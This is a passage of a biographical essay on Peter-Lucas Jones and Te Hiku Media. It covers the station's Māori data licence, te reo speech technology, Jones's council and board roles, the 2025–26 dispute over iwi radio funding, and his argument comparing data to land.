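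In practice the station relies more on keeping its models and training data on its own machines. IEEE Spectrum writes that the station "released" the speech model under the licence, but Duncan and colleagues state that their models are not public. Both statements can be true if outsiders can send audio to the model through Papa Reo without receiving a copy of it.

Hao reported in 2022 that no organisation other than Te Hiku Media had used the licence. She presumably meant the licence for the data, since Afed was already working with the station's tools. Interest has grown since. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) explains that Te Hiku Media's small team can't answer every request and puts Indigenous groups first, but it does not name an outside licensee. The wording may deter some applicants, because the station calls it a "living license" that will change "as we see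 fit", and a company's lawyers are unlikely to welcome terms the other side can rewrite. The idea behind the licence has had more influence than the document. Kathleen Siminyu of Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of donated speech, told Hao in 2022 that Mozilla was exploring a licence that would give language communities similar control.

The licence is also somewhat at odds with open-source principles, under which anyone may use, change and share software. Te Hiku Media has relied on open tools from Mozilla and NVIDIA and on free Spanish recordings, yet it does not share its own data on the same terms. In *Digital Sovereignty*, recorded around a 2019 workshop in Hawaiʻi, Jones talks about the opportunities open source offers Indigenous communities. The station argues that open access mostly benefits those with the money and engineers to exploit it, and that few Māori have either.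 This is a reasonable argument for withholding recordings from large companies, but a weaker one for withholding them from a university researcher who only wants to check an error rate.

### Phones and smaller languages

Most people will use te reo software only if it is on their phones, and Jones and Mahelona accept that this will one day mean working with large technology companies. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told Hao that a website that reads text aloud is no substitute for a tool on everybody's phone. Keith and colleagues ran into this problem two years later. They could install their synthetic voices on Windows, but Apple devices, which many blind and non-speaking people use, make it hard for outsiders to add a voice. The team would have to persuade each maker of assistive apps to include the voices or write its own app.

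Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises the Indigenous AI Network, doubts that many others can follow Te Hiku Media's example. Māori are numerous enough to supply 2,500 volunteers and a data scientist like Moses, but Lewis told Hao that most communities "are not big enough for those happy accidents to occur". The Makah language of the Pacific Northwest, for example, has about a dozen speakers. If each read for as long as the average Māori volunteer, together they would produce an hour and a half of speech.

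Languages closely related to te reo may need much less data. A Cook Islands researcher started from the Māori data and reached roughly 70% accuracy with tens of hours of recordings. The Hawaiian voice took less than one hour, although a reviewer noticed that it stressed some words in a Māori way. A model trained on Māori would be of little help with Makah, which is not a close relative and can express a whole English sentence in a single word. Caroline Running Wolf, who is working on speech recognition for Makah with her husband Michael, told Hao that they had not considered it until they heard about Te Hiku Media.

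## National posts, public recognition and Jones's arguments

Since 2014, Jones has held public posts alongside his job at Te Hiku Media, most of them on bodies that fund or run Māori culture and media. He first served for about two years on the Arts Council, which governs Creative New Zealand, the agency that gives public money to artists and arts organisations. In Creative New Zealand's *New Arts Council appointments* (2016), the arts minister, Maggie Barry, thanked him as an outgoing member.

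In December 2016 Jones joined the board of Māori Television, now Whakaata Māori, for a renewable three-year term. According to Scoop, he was chosen by Te Pūtahi Paoho, an electoral college that represented Māori interests in the broadcaster's governance. The board's chair, Georgina te Heuheu, valued his experience with digital platforms because the broadcaster was trying to build audiences beyond television. Whakaata Māori dates the appointment to February 2017, but Scoop's *Jamie Tuuta appointed Chairman Māori Television board* gives 23 December 2016, which fits the announcement made three days later.

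Government ministers and Te Mātāwai, a body that represents iwi and Māori in language revitalisation, jointly appointed Jones deputy chair of the Māori Television Service board in May 2018. In Te Mātāwai's *Fresh leadership for the Māori Television Service board*, the organisation's co-chair Waihoroi Shortland calls the joint decision an example of "genuine partnership between Māori and the Crown". Jones had taken Shortland's seat on the board in 2016.

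Jones has probably left that board. Whakaata Māori's website still listed him as deputy chair in May 2026, but his biography on the NeurIPS website calls him the former deputy chair. The biography must date from after October 2025, because it also mentions the end of his time on the regional council. It gives no date for his departure from the broadcaster.

The same biography lists him as chair of Te Whakaruruhau o Ngā Reo Irirangi Māori, the national network of iwi radio stations, which represents the stations but does not distribute their funding. He also chairs Te Rūnanga Nui o Te Aupōuri, the governing council of the iwi for which he once negotiated with the Crown. He held both posts by 2022 and still does, but it is unclear when he took up either. A biography for a psychiatrists' conference adds that he chairs the Te Aupōuri Treaty Settlement Trust.

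His posts in science are less clear. The Maurice Wilkins Centre, which researches serious human diseases, appointed him to its board in February 2022, when he was already on the board of Te Pūnaha Matatini, the research centre for complex systems. Jones calls himself *he mema poari*, a board member, of both centres in the Māori text of his council candidate statement, but an "advisory member" in the English text. A World Economic Forum profile written after the TIME listing still describes him as a board member of Te Pūnaha Matatini. The NeurIPS biography mentions neither centre, so he may have left both.

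### Northland Regional Council

Jones stood for Northland Regional Council in October 2022. The council's work includes managing the region's water, pollution and flood protection, and it had just created Te Raki, a region-wide Māori constituency with two seats. His candidate statement probably dates from this campaign, since it mentions no experience as a councillor. In it, he lists data sovereignty among the issues facing the region, along with the climate crisis, pollution control and food security.

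He won the second seat with 3,597 votes, behind Tui Shortland's 4,922, according to Northland Regional Council's *Declaration of Results of Election* (2022). They were the constituency's first councillors, as the council noted in *Five new faces confirmed* (2022).

Both lost their seats in October 2025. Northland Regional Council's *Declaration of Results of Election and Poll* (2025) puts Jones third with 3,882 votes, behind Pita Tipene, a former chair of the Waitangi National Trust (6,515), and Arama Morunga of Te Pāti Māori, the Māori Party (5,297). Jones received 285 more votes than in 2022, but his share fell from 33% to 20% because the total cast for all candidates rose by about three quarters.

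On the same day, Northland voters chose by 31,539 votes to 30,878 to remove the council's Māori constituencies from 2028. Stone (2025) reports in *Northland Regional Council election sees major turnover* that Tipene said the result reflected people's limited understanding of Māori culture.

### Māori radio funding in 2025 and 2026

Two months after he lost his council seat, Jones was defending the budgets of the iwi stations, which depend on Te Māngai Pāho, the state agency that funds Māori broadcasting. According to its *Iwi Radio*, the agency supports 21 of them and has no money for more. The agency had a permanent budget of about NZ$50 million a year. The previous government had given it another $16 million in temporary funding, which was due to expire on 30 June 2026.

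The temporary money made up nearly a quarter of the total. People in the industry expected cuts of 20 to 30%, according to Waatea News' *Cuts to Māori broadcasting loom large as 2025 ends* (2025). On 9 December 2025 Waatea News published an interview with Jones about the changes to radio funding, and in March 2026 he set out the network's case in detail.

Radio Waatea, an Auckland station, had produced hourly news bulletins in te reo for about 20 years when Te Māngai Pāho let its contract end on 31 March 2026. In Waatea News' *Māori media leader warns of serious fallout from radio news cuts* (2026), Jones warned that small stations relied on shared bulletins and would struggle to provide consistent news without them. Waatea had a stake in the story because it was losing a contract worth about $1 million a year.

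The agency told Te Ao Māori News that it had commissioned an independent review and wanted better quality and less duplication (*Pressure mounts over proposed Māori media funding cuts as Government defends position*, 2026). It is paying for a new national news hub, Te Iho, which will make about 250 fifteen-minute news programmes a year for iwi stations. The stations will therefore get shared news again, but once each weekday instead of every hour. Two urban Māori organisations paid to keep Waatea's bulletins going in the short term.

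Jones's posts connected him to both sides of the dispute. Whakaata Māori, which leads the new hub, still named him as deputy chair on its website while he was criticising the end of the old service on behalf of radio.

Paewai (2026) reports in *Māori radio network says funding cuts threaten survival of iwi stations* that the iwi stations agreed unanimously at a meeting to refuse any reduction in funding and to consider going to court. Jones made a wider legal argument on the RNZ programme RUKU, saying that Māori radio was a right under the Treaty of Waitangi because the state had agreed to it as a remedy for its failure to protect te reo. He argued that Te Māngai Pāho acts for the Crown, so a cut by the agency is a cut by the Crown. For him, the question was whether the Crown could "dismantle a treaty remedy without Māori consent".

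The Māori development minister, Tama Potaka, answered that the agency made its own funding decisions and that its permanent budget was intact. He said the previous government would have made the extra money permanent if it had believed in it.

Jones's point about delegation is persuasive, because a government could otherwise escape any Treaty obligation by handing it to an agency. It is harder to show that an obligation to protect te reo requires a particular sum. The $16 million increase was temporary from the start, so ending it is not obviously the same as dismantling the remedy. But a station that had hired staff with the money would have to let them go either way. No court ruled on the question, because the network dropped its threat to sue shortly before the Budget. Potaka said he was pleased that "Peter Lucas Jones and others" were not going ahead, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Iwi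 radio drops threat of lawsuit as budget decisions loom* (2026).

On 28 May the government announced $48 million for Māori broadcasting over four years. The New Zealand Government's *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori* (2026) says the money will help Māori media adapt to digital change, commission new programmes in te reo and train staff. If the government spreads the money evenly, it comes to $12 million a year, which is $4 million a year less than the expired funding. If all of it also goes through the agency, the cut to the agency's budget would be about 6% instead of about 24%.

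That was a much better result than the stations had feared, but it is unclear how much of it was due to Jones. Paewai's *$48m boost for Māori broadcasting* (2026) reports that the government had kept the $48 million in contingency to deal with the expiring funds. Ministers had therefore planned for the problem before they announced the Budget. The legal threat may have strengthened their resolve or made no difference. The announcement did not promise iwi radio a fixed share, and The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho’s vision for Māori news* (2026) later reported that the government had still not explained how it would divide the money.

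### TIME, NeurIPS and other recognition

Outside New Zealand, Jones is better known for the station's software than for any of these posts. TIME included him in its AI list, published on 5 September 2024. Its entry credits the team at Te Hiku Media with building the speech recogniser, and Jones with insisting that the technology belong to his community and benefit it directly.

Jones made the same distinction after the TIME dinner in San Francisco, where he met the Google researcher Ray Kurzweil and Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD. He said of the station's tools that "it's not one person that achieves this", the NZ Herald reported. RNZ's *Māori media company head Peter-Lucas Jones named on TIME magazine list* (2024) called the station's accuracy the best in the world, a stronger claim than TIME made.

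He gave his NeurIPS keynote later that year at Indigenous in AI/ML, an event for Indigenous researchers within the conference.

In 2025 Jones received the Te Tihi Award at the Māori business awards for Te Tai Tokerau. According to the conference biography, the award recognised his promotion of Māori data sovereignty abroad and his use of AI to preserve language and culture. The ceremony took place in Whangārei on 7 March (Ling, 2025, *Far North Roading wins top honour at Māori Business Excellence Awards*). In *Empire of AI* (2025), her critical book about OpenAI, Karen Hao returned to the station's story and presented it as an alternative to the way large companies build AI.

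### Data as land

Jones's best-known argument compares data to land. He told TIME that without "control, governance, and ongoing guardianship" of their data, Indigenous people "will be landless in the digital world, too". In an RNZ interview, he linked data ownership to the alienation of Māori land and the loss of language, and said there was something to learn from that history.

One objection to comparing data with land is that data can be copied. A family could no longer farm its land after the Crown took it, but Te Hiku Media still has its recording of an elder after a company copies it. For example, OpenAI's training of Whisper on te reo recordings did not stop the station from improving its own model. The comparison fails if "landless" means having nothing left to work with.

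But Jones spoke to TIME about control, which can be lost through copying. A company with a copy of a recording can decide what to train on it, who may use the result and whether a mispronounced word is good enough to release. In one respect, this loss is harder to reverse than the loss of land. A Treaty settlement can return Crown-owned land to an iwi, but nobody can be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a recording, and nobody can remove what a model has learned from it without retraining the model.

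The history of land sales strengthens the comparison. A sale to the Crown could be lawful and still leave a tribe with too little to live on. Companies that want voice recordings also approach speakers one at a time, but the dialect and family history in a recording belong to other people as well. This is a good reason for a group to have some say over what its members pass on, but it leaves open how much, and what should happen when a speaker disagrees with the group.

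The argument also depends on who benefits. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) quotes the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who warns that value leaves Māori communities when they keep giving data to companies that "don't care about us". Craig compares these companies' conduct to the Doctrine of Discovery, the principle by which European powers claimed the lands of non-Christian peoples. She treats data as something to look after rather than own. This is close to the station's idea of guardianship and avoids some of the problems with the word "ownership" in Jones's RNZ interview.

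However, one group's benefit does not always reduce another's. A free foreign app that teaches passable te reo could help a Māori family in Auckland or Sydney without taking anything from Kaitāia. It would do harm if it drew users and funding away from Māori developers, or spread bad pronunciation that the station then had to correct. The land comparison therefore works best as a warning about losing control and income, and how much is lost depends on what the company does with its copy.

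### Language, respect and economic gain

Jones also argues that te reo needs a digital future if it is to remain "an option for communication in the world that our mokopuna [grandchildren] will live in". If their phones and software work only in English, even those who speak te reo well will have to switch languages many times a day. By this argument, te reo needs digital tools to survive, though they may not be enough.

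Te reo is also less certain to lack such tools now that commercial chatbots can write its standard form. The speech of the Far North is much more at risk of going without them, because a foreign company has little reason to spend money on it. Jones told RNZ that Indigenous communities want to develop technology as well as use it. Developing their own makes the most practical difference for regional speech.

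Jones also told TIME that greater respect for a language "may" shape how people regard others, though he did not offer evidence for this. New Zealand's history gives some support to a link between the two, since the Native Schools were part of a wider policy of assimilating Māori as a people. It is weaker evidence that respect for the language would improve attitudes towards Māori. Politicians can value the language and still disagree about Māori institutions. Potaka, for example, calls te reo "one of the great taonga of this country", while the coalition government he serves in prefers to direct funding by need rather than ethnicity.

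Jones described the station's work to TIME as *mana motuhake*, being in control of one's destiny, and as a way to build an economic future for people whose prospects colonisation had reduced. Te Hiku Media's jobs and training benefit Kaitāia, but they depend heavily on government grants, so they don't yet show that Māori can make a living from their own data. According to the World Economic Forum's profile of Jones, he has to protect iwi data while meeting the needs of funders.

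Jones has said much less about other dangers of AI. He observed that some people on the TIME list "express alarm about dangers" and also see opportunities to solve international problems. He did not say which dangers they meant or whether he shared their alarm, so the remark is not evidence of his views on catastrophic risk. In his council statement, he describes environmental damage in Northland as a constant challenge but does not connect it to the electricity or water that AI uses.
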